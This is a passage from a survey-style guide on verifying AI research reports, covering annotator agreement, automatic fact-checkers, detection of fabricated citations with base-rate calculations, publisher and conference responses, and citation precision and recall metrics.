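Another person can use this record to see why the annotator accepted the number but doubted the conclusion, and to continue the search from the last row.

### What a second person should do

A second annotator can either check the first one's evidence or search again from scratch. AVeriTeC used the first method. A new annotator saw only the claim, details such as its date and speaker, and the first annotator's questions and answers, then gave a verdict without searching. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both the search and the check, and the organisers discarded the claim if the verdicts differed again. About 27% of the claims in the final dataset needed this second round, so the check caught many records that did not justify their verdicts.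 Annotation cost €40,835 in total, or about €9 per finished claim.

However, like Niwa and colleagues' validation, this check can't reveal evidence that the first annotator missed. To test the search as well, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had different annotators redo 100 claims, starting with the questions. The agreement between the two sets of verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.619. With four possible labels, the correction is

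$$\kappa=\frac{P-\tfrac14}{1-\tfrac14}$$

where $P$ is the share of claims that received the same label both times. A $\kappa$ of 0.619 therefore means that the labels matched for about 71% of the claims. Even this figure probably flatters ordinary web searching, because the annotators had the professional fact-checker's article in front of them. They could not cite it, but they could read its reasoning and follow its links. Nobody has written such an article about a fresh claim in a model's report.

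*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions. One annotator wrote a question and an answer and linked to a supporting page. A second annotator then searched for the answer without seeing the first annotator's. The organisers kept the question only if the answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

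A third annotator later answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56. The grader had wrongly rejected 15, the annotator had made a mistake in 13, and the other 28 revealed problems with the question or its stored answer. They therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. For some of those 28 questions, reputable sources disagreed. For example, Wikipedia and History.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

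The 3% estimate doesn't include mistakes that all three annotators shared. They could easily have shared some, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions and a second website may have taken its facts from Wikipedia. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rechecked part of the benchmark by comparing the original sources with answers from several models that could search the web. They removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Their earlier filtering had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which made faulty questions more likely to remain, so the 12% doesn't show that the original estimate was wrong by a factor of four.

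The revision also replaced some exact numbers with ranges. For example, it accepts any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. Allowing ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% with no change to its answers. Annotators checking a figure such as "3.2 times" need the same kind of rule, written down before they search, or they will disagree about whether to accept 3.1.

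SimpleQA's method is the better test of a search, but its organisers could discard every question on which people disagreed. An evaluator checking a report must also deal with disputed claims, which may matter most. The two methods combine well. A second annotator can search independently, then compare records with the first and use any disagreement to find a source one of them missed. This roughly doubles the work of searching, so it is easier to justify for a report's central claims than for all of them.

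### When the web is not enough

Even a careful search works only if the annotator can recognise the answer. GPQA tests this with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that searching would be of little help. As summarised in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Specialists in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions whose flaws they recognised afterwards.

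Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people guessed whenever they could not work out the answer, a score of 34% corresponds to solving about 12% of the questions, and 65% to solving about 53%. The gap would be smaller for ordinary claims, which nobody has designed to be hard to look up. But the GPQA results suggest that searching may not be enough to verify claims that depend on several steps of technical reasoning, because no page states the answer in a form that an outsider can match to the question.

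Models have since become very good at these questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the test among its legacy evaluations. The Diamond set contains the 198 questions that two specialists both answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong, so the model's score is not directly comparable with the specialists' 65% on the full set. Still, a non-specialist with a search engine would struggle to judge such a model's answers in these fields.

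### Automatic searching

An automatic verifier faces the same choices of what to search for and which pages to trust. Poor queries can make it miss much of the available evidence. For 20 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues searched Google using each claim and questions from a small language model, and found useful evidence for 9. Searching with the human annotators' questions would have found it for 16. The sample is tiny and newer models write much better queries, but even the human questions failed for the other 4.

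Live searches also make verifiers hard to compare, because the web changes between tests. AVeriTeC therefore comes with a fixed store of about 1,000 web articles per claim. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no evidence, chose the correct one of four labels for 53.2% of the 500 development claims, while InFact, a system that used the same model with the store, reached 72.4%. Without evidence, GPT-4o did worse than a program that labels every claim "refuted", which would be correct for 61% of them.

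Sources that already contain the verdict can make a verifier look more capable than it is. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tests 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Built-in web search gave moderate gains for OpenAI's models, while Google's rarely found relevant sources. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score, averaged over six possible ratings, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. But those articles explain the ratings the models had to predict. The result shows that a model can use a published fact-check, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a claim that nobody has checked. AVeriTeC guards against this problem by banning citations of fact-checking articles.

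SAFE is one of the best-known automatic methods. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a model decontextualises each atomic claim and decides whether it is relevant to the question. The model then writes a Google query, reads the results and repeats the search, five times by default, before giving a label. They compared it with FActScore, which relies on a single Wikipedia page, and with their own method, BAFE. BAFE checks a claim against a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if that page doesn't support it. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 atomic claims from biographies, and their majority label served as the standard:

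| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore failed when the evidence was on a different page. For instance, the director of *The Devil's Advocate* is missing from the article on the actor Lanny Flaherty but appears in the article on the film. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues think that irrelevant results sometimes distracted the model. But BAFE's advantage depends heavily on the subject. Wikipedia covers the lives of many well-known people but rarely includes the gene counts from a particular soil trial.

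### Why search snippets fail on research reports

The same kind of method does much worse on DeepFact-Bench, Huang and colleagues' collection of 944 claims from deep research reports. Their comparison used the test set, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model for every verifier. The four cheapest systems rely on search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. VeriScore makes a single pass, Factcheck-GPT retrieves evidence and judges whether it agrees with the claim, and FIRE decides after each search whether to answer or search again. GPT-Researcher searches in several rounds and retrieves relevant passages. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own verifier, works through whole documents.

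| Verifier | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were supported | Supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
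| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

Accuracy here is based on only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". Roughly 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that labeled every claim "supported" would have been about as accurate as the best snippet-based system and more accurate than the other three.

The snippet-based systems mostly failed by rejecting good claims. Huang and colleagues explain that a single passage rarely states a research report's claim in full. For the manure sentence, an article's abstract might describe resistance genes only as "more abundant" in treated fields. The ratio would be in a table, the antibiotic in a column heading, and the definition of an untreated field in the methods section. A snippet contains a sentence or two, usually from the abstract, so the verifier doesn't receive the 3.2 ratio and labels the claim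 "unsupported".

GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake. It accepted almost every supported claim but also a large share of the unsupported ones, because it treated a source on the right topic as support. With a larger search budget, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and the cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim. As with SAFE's repeated queries, GPT-Researcher found more pages but didn't examine any of them more closely.

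DeepFact-Eval writes up to five queries and has a cheaper model summarise the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about details that each document's summary left out, such as which antibiotic a ratio refers to, and this step seems decisive. If the evidence is still insufficient, the system runs a second round of searches before giving a verdict. Switching the underlying model to GPT-5 raised accuracy to 87.2%. With Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, the system still scored 72.5%, well above the snippet-based systems running on GPT-4.1. The way a verifier reads its sources therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

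The benchmark may somewhat favour DeepFact-Eval, because specialists revised the labels partly by judging evidence that versions of DeepFact-Eval had found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a benchmark to the way a verifier searches. A system could then lose points for finding good evidence elsewhere. This could account for some of DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher, but it is unlikely to explain why the snippet-based systems missed 42% to 63% of the supported claims.

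At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $460 for a report with 400 claims, or $46 for a sample of 40. Checking ten related claims together, so that they share documents, would cut the cost of the full report to about $84 but lower accuracy by seven points. BAFE suggests saving money by accepting whatever a cheap check supports and spending the rest of the budget on what it rejects. This is risky for research reports because about a quarter of the claims SAFE accepted on DeepFact-Bench were unsupported.

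## Checking that a cited work exists

A citation gives the annotator a place to start searching, provided the cited work exists. The annotator can prove that it exists by finding one reliable record of it. Proving that a work doesn't exist is much harder, because a search can also fail because the databases are incomplete or the reference contains a typing error.

### From a failed lookup to a fabricated citation

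The quickest check uses the DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's record of a work. The annotator should compare that record with the citation, since a real DOI can belong to an unrelated paper. A missing DOI is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. Only 46% of the valid references to machine learning papers collected for *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark that tests citation checkers, had one.

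The next step is to search for the title. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HALLUCITECHECKER*, point out that references often shorten authors' names and venues but usually give the title in full. Their tool accepts a reference if a database contains a title with a similarity of at least 0.9. A common way to measure similarity is

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d}{L}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other and $L$ is the length of the longer title. "Attention Is All You Want" is four edits from "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. At 25 characters, the similarity is 0.84, so the tool would reject the altered title. The same four edits in a title of 80 characters would give 0.95 and pass. The annotator therefore has to read close matches word by word, then compare the authors, venue and year. Some differences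 are innocent, because a paper often appears first as a preprint, with an earlier date and sometimes a slightly different list of authors.

If one database has no record of a work, the annotator should try others, because absence from one database is very weak evidence of an error. Kim and colleagues compared rules for combining Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging a reference when any of the three lacked its title caught 84% of the bad references but also flagged 73% of the real ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked the title cut the false positive rate to 5% but caught just 25% of the bad references, partly because many of them have a genuine title and contain errors elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' tool, bibtex-updater, also flags references that contradict a record, which is good evidence of an error. It caught 82% of the bad references with a false positive rate of 5%.

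A person should then search for the work. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2027), Denny, Barbre and colleagues did this for 464 suspicious references in computing education papers. If the first search found no credible record, a second reviewer tried bibliographic databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the open web. They called a reference hallucinated only if these searches failed and the reference contained something provably false.

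One such reference credited Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the study's authors, with "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study". It gave pages 36–42 of a 2020 conference's proceedings, but no article in those proceedings begins on page 36. This is much stronger evidence that the reference is fabricated than a failed title search, because the proceedings list everything the conference published. For Lindqvist and Okafor's article in the manure sentence, the annotator could check the journal's table of contents for 2019. If the citation doesn't name a journal and a search finds nothing, the annotator should record "not found" instead of "fabricated".

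Checking the reference as printed is also worthwhile, because the publisher's records can be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match those records. In 229 of them, the PDF was correct and the records were wrong.

### Fourteen kinds of error

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, of which 1,490 have errors. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones by altering real references or asking a model to invent new ones. They sorted the errors into 14 types by how much work a person needs to detect them:

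| Difficulty | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | DOI that leads nowhere; invented venue; placeholder authors; future date | The authors are "John Doe and Jane Smith" |
| Medium | Real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; wrong authors; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; missing authors | A paper from the NeurIPS conference appears under ICML, another conference |
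| Hard | Title wrong by a word or two; realistic but entirely invented work; preprint with the wrong venue and year | "Attention Is All You Want" |

Each reference also has labels for six sub-tests: whether the DOI resolves, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is real and correct, the required fields are complete, and the databases agree. These labels show why a checker missed an error. If only the title is wrong, as in "Attention Is All You Want", the reference passes four sub-tests and fails on the title and on agreement between databases. A checker that looks up only the DOI would accept this reference. Such a checker caught 22% of the errors in HALLMARK's development set.

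### Whether a wrong venue makes a citation fabricated

Four of the 14 types describe works that a reader could find: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a conference paper, missing authors, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. If a fabricated citation is one to a work that does not exist, these are errors but not fabrications. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers under different definitions, and the choice changed which one came first. The scores below are correlations between the checker's verdicts and the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

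| Checker | All 14 types are errors | The four types are left out | Flagging the four types is a mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |

The combined system sends a reference to the language model only if bibtex-updater can't decide. It flagged 99% of the references with the four disputed errors, while bibtex-updater alone flagged 60%. Flagging these references helps a copy editor who wants every mistake corrected, but it would lead a conference to accuse authors of inventing papers that exist.

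The disputed types make up 27% of the errors in that test but only 4 of the 72 real-world cases that Kim and colleagues classified, while 40 of the 72 were entirely invented works. The definition may therefore matter less in practice than the table suggests. But the cases came from investigations of hallucinated citations, and the investigators had little reason to collect wrong venues. HALLMARK also counts as serious errors some titles that differ from the original only by a hyphen, a missing article or a British spelling, which most readers would call typos.

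Conferences disagree about the definition too. Kim and colleagues report that ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and they explicitly exclude swapped authors. Under this rule, another of Denny and colleagues' examples would pass, because it gives a real paper's title with the wrong year and three wrong authors. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, are much stricter. Their criterion is

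$$S_c=\prod_{k}\mathbf{1}[m_k\text{ is consistent with }\hat m_k]$$

where $m_k$ is what the citation gives for field $k$, $\hat m_k$ is what the authoritative record gives, and the fields are title, authors, identifier, venue and year. A single inconsistent field makes the product zero and the citation "fake", though the rules tolerate variations in names and differences between a preprint and its published version.

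When checking a model's claims, it makes sense to record invented articles separately from wrong venues, because an invented article leaves the claim without the evidence it appears to have, while a wrong venue only wastes a few minutes of the reader's time.

### How often models invent references

Models that answer without searching must produce references from what they learned in training. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes the best-known early test, by Walters and Wilder in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

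Later tests don't show steady progress. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found fabrication rates from 14% to 95%. In Naser's test of ten models, the rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 49% for its predecessor. Both studies automatically checked tens or hundreds of thousands of references, and some of those they counted as fabricated must be real. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 such references, it found 8. But an error of that size can't explain a range from 14% to 95%, so the choice of model clearly matters.

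Fabrication rates also depend on what the model is asked for. All ten models Naser tested fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by an average of 19 percentage points. Naser also cites a study of GPT-4o in which 28% to 29% of references on less familiar mental disorders were fabricated, compared with 6% for major depression. The likely reason is that new or obscure papers appear in the training data far less often than famous ones, if at all. Annotators are also least likely to recognise obscure works and most likely to miss them in a database.

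Comparing several models' answers can filter out many invented references. When at least three of the models Naser tested cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. But models are more likely to agree on famous works, so this helps least with lesser-known ones, which most need checking.

### Dead and invented links in deep research reports

A deep research system should be able to copy each reference from a page it has opened, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found many broken links in reports and answers from ten systems, two of them deep research agents. When a link failed, the researchers looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if they found a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as invented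 if they didn't.

Across the systems, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% were apparently invented. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates. It averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's agent averaged 41, of which between one and two were invented. Most of its failed links had once worked, which suggests that it found real pages through an outdated index.

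Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that blocked automated visitors. However, the archive test would count a real page that nobody archived as invented, so the rates could also be too high. A broken link doesn't prove that the cited work is fabricated, since a model can give the wrong address for a real article, so an annotator who finds one should still check the title and authors. A working link may also lead to an unrelated page.

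Much of this problem is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had just flagged. For the three larger models, between 10% and 20% of links remained unclassified, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Most of these links probably work, but an annotator would have to open them to check.

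### Fabricated citations in published papers

Fabricated citations are much rarer in published papers than in models' answers, perhaps because authors and reviewers catch most of them before publication. The largest biomedical audit, by Topaz and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference, an automatic system compared the title with the record under the claimed identifier. If they didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the title. The audit counted a work found under another identifier as a reference error and a work found nowhere as fabricated.

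The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, 246 of which contained at least three. In *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's university, describes a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake. According to CIDRAP, the fake references fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic and named real urologists as authors.

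Fabricated references are quickly becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP reports rates of 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The 56.9 figure must count references rather than affected papers, because one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

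These numbers are probably far too low. The validation found that 91% of the references flagged as fabricated were fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that it did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the audit also covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. An invented article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could find it only if the reference carried another article's identifier.

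A different method gives a much higher figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references by Zhao and colleagues (not the team that studied response length). They measured the share of titles missing from the main databases, then subtracted the share missing before language models were common. For 2025, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references across four collections and a rate of 0.27% in PubMed Central, the archive Topaz and colleagues used. That is about twenty times the *Lancet* audit's rate for the end of 2025, which was about 0.013% of the references it checked. The higher estimate includes references without identifiers, but it would also include any other rise in unmatched titles, such as more citations of websites. The true rate probably lies between the two.

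Computer science shows the same trend. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from machine learning and security conferences. Their system flagged 2,530 references, and people confirmed that 739 of them, in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Some of the invalid references are surely ordinary human errors, since the 2020–2024 period includes nearly three years before ChatGPT. According to Denny and colleagues, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that the number of affected papers at language-processing conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

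Language models are the most likely cause of the recent rise, but neither of the two large audits can show who or what invented a particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Invented references survive because authors and reviewers check them carelessly. In Xu and colleagues' survey, which received 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted copying references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

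### Why most flags can be false

Because fabricated references are rare in published papers, even an accurate checker will raise mostly false alarms. If a checker catches a share $r$ of fabricated references, wrongly flags a share $f$ of real ones, and a share $p$ of all references is fabricated, then the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

The best system in HALLMARK, the combination of bibtex-updater and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 99% of fabricated references ($r=0.99$) and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones ($f=0.037$). If 1% of 10,000 references are fabricated, it catches 99 of the 100 fabricated ones but also flags 366 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 21% of its flags are correct. If one reference in 24,000 is fabricated, as in the *Lancet* audit, only about 0.1% of its flags are correct, or one in 900.

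Most of the other checkers would do worse. The last column below applies the formula to results from HALLMARK's development set, treating all 14 error types as fabrications:

| Checker | Errors caught | Real references flagged | Correct flags if 1% are fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.6% |
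| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.1, with up to five lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 2.0% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 21.3% |

Database access didn't help GPT-5.1 much, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Models had even more trouble with recent papers. When Kim and colleagues tested eleven models on real biomedical papers from 2026, each model wrongly flagged at least 94% of them, usually on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. Deep research reports often cite papers from the past year, so a model working from memory is a poor choice for checking their references.

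Even the 3.7% is optimistic. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and they treat its results as an upper bound on performance. The combined system's false positive rate was 5.8% on a second set of machine learning references and 18.9% on biomedical ones. HALLMARK also supplies each reference in a clean, structured format, while most tools have to extract references from a PDF. Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems, from three real documents. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, the tool by Sakai and colleagues, flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the bad ones.

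False alarms would create a lot of work for a large conference. The papers in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 39 references each. If a checker wrongly flags 3.7% of real references, independently, then 77% of papers with no fabricated references will receive at least one flag. With 20,000 submissions, people would have to review nearly 29,000 wrongly flagged references. Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 for about a month to review 2,530 flags. At that pace, reviewing the conference's false alarms would take one person about 15 years.

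Adding a second automatic check would still leave most flags wrong. If one reference in 24,000 is fabricated, a second checker with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would raise the share of correct flags from 0.1% to only 3%. In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because both checkers would wrongly flag an unindexed thesis.

A better approach is to flag far fewer references. Xu and colleagues' system tried academic databases, a web search and a second reading of the reference before flagging it, and 29% of its flags were correct even though only about one reference in 3,000 proved invalid. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged only about one real reference in 270,000. Both systems looked mainly for missing titles, so they ignored many lesser errors. Such caution also misses an unknown number of fabrications, which may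 be acceptable when estimating a trend but is less so when checking the central source of a medical claim.

The combined system's flags are also more likely to be correct for someone checking a model's answer than for a journal editor. If a model answers without searching and fabricates 30% of its references, 92% of the flags would be correct. The annotator should still look up each flagged reference, but few of those lookups will be wasted.

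### What conferences and arXiv did

Peer reviewers had missed many of these references. Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero report scanning 300 papers under review for another machine learning conference and finding more than 50 hallucinations, each missed by three to five reviewers.

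In November 2025, ICLR (2025) repeated an earlier warning that hallucinated references violate its code of ethics, and said it was already rejecting papers with such references without further review. ICLR (2026) described how it enforced the rule across more than 19,000 submissions. A program extracted each paper's references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, therefore checked the flags, and then the program chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 submissions for rule violations of all kinds but does not say how many had fabricated references.

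Other conferences also acted in 2026. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rejected submissions in which reviewers had found non-existent references, then discovered more than 100 further cases among accepted papers during its final checks. GPTZero announced that its detector would check every reference in every submission to EMNLP, another conference in the field, and that senior committee members would review the references it flagged. A paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected, and its authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

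That is a severe penalty for a reference that is only "unverifiable", since a real but obscure report can be unverifiable too. The detector may also miss many fabrications. GPTZero flagged 338 of the 467 faulty citations that Shi and colleagues collected from real manuscripts. Some of the 129 it missed may be real papers with small errors, which their strict definition of "fake" includes, but a clean result still doesn't prove that every reference exists.

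In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a language model's output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first, according to FlowingData (2026), which reproduces the announcement. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The base-rate calculation supports their doubts, since an automatic flag is far from incontrovertible evidence and someone has to search by hand.

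Correcting papers already in print has been slower. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland. Some of the fabricated references had already spread to other papers, including systematic reviews that inform clinical care. So an annotator who sees an unfamiliar work cited in several articles still needs to find the work itself.

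## Checking that a cited work supports the claim

With the cited work open, an annotator can check the manure sentence by seeing whether Lindqvist and Okafor's article gives the figure of 3.2, without knowing how many resistance genes manure adds to soil. If a model has to show its source for each claim, people who couldn't have answered the question themselves may still be able to check the answer. Researchers call the link between a claim and its source "attribution", and evaluators have checked it as a substitute for specialist knowledge since about 2021.

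### From quotations to a standard

In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and collected quotations so that raters could judge its answers without repeating the research. GopherCite added a guarantee that the quotations were real, though they could still be misleading. Menick and colleagues gave the model a special syntax for quoting and, while the model was using it, allowed only text that matched a retrieved document exactly.

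Rashkin and colleagues asked raters to judge whether one could truthfully say "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source and *s* is the statement. Raters first decided, with the source hidden, whether they understood the statement, and then compared it with the source. The wording doesn't have to match. A paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, because the reader only has to subtract. But a summary fails if it leaves out important context or changes even a small detail.

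Nine trained annotators with no background in linguistics did the rating, and by the end they took an average of 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer. However, they could flag an item, which removed it from their queue, if its source required expert knowledge to understand, as nearly all sources cited in research reports do.

### Citation precision and recall

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) turned this test into two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Every statement about the world counts, even "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

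$$\text{recall}=\frac{S}{M},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $M$ is the number of statements, $S$ is the number of statements fully supported by their citations, and $N$ is the number of citations. $T_{fs}$ counts citations that each support a whole statement alone. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that support part of a statement, but only when no single citation supports all of it and its citations together do. Without $T_{ps}$, a system would lose points for combining two sources that each support part of a statement.

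An invented passage of four sentences shows how the scores work:

| Sentence | What the citations support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Treated fields held 3.2 times as many resistance genes. [1] | [1] supports all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The genes lasted six months and reached a depth of one metre. [2][3] | [2] supports the duration, [3] the depth | Yes | 2 of 2 |
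| Manure is the main route to nearby wells. [1][4] | [1] supports none of it, [4] only that manure is one route | No | 0 of 2 |
| Septic tanks contribute little. | No citation | No | none |

Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Citation [4] does not count because it supports only part of its sentence and the rest is unsupported.

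A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Deleting the last sentence would raise recall to 67% without improving the rest. *DeepTRACE* (2025) adds a measure called citation thoroughness. It counts all the pairs in which a source supports a statement, then takes the share that the answer cites. In its example, four of the answer's seven citations are accurate, but there are ten such pairs, so thoroughness is 40%. Thoroughness matters less to an annotator, who needs just one good source per claim.

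Evaluators also have to decide which sentences a citation covers, and this choice can change both scores for the same text. Liu and colleagues count a citation only for the sentence that contains it. Other evaluators let a citation at the end of a passage cover the uncited sentences before it.

### Misattributions an annotator must catch

A misattributed citation passes every check in the previous section, because the work is real and its details are correct. The invented cases below show what it takes to notice the common kinds, along with a false alarm:

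| Problem | In the source | In the report | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 2.3 times as many genes | 3.2 times as many | Full text, if the number is only in a table |
| Dropped qualifier | An increase in the four weeks after spreading | An increase | Full text, and expertise to judge whether the limit matters |
| Correlation turned into cause | More resistance genes in wells close to treated fields | Manure contaminates wells | Often just the abstract, but expertise if the study's design might show cause |
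| Review cited for another paper's finding | A ratio quoted from an earlier trial | The review's authors measured the ratio | The review's full text, then the trial |
| Abstract with less detail than the claim | "More abundant" in the abstract, 3.2 in a table | 3.2 times as many | Full text, which may show that nothing is wrong |

Some unsupported citations are easy to catch once the annotator reads the right page. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. But SimpleQA's designers wanted answers that would not change over time.

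In other cases, catching the error depends on what the annotator knows. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a GPT-4 answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way. The cited source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current both ways and use less energy. A layperson might overlook the difference between the two terms and accept the citation.

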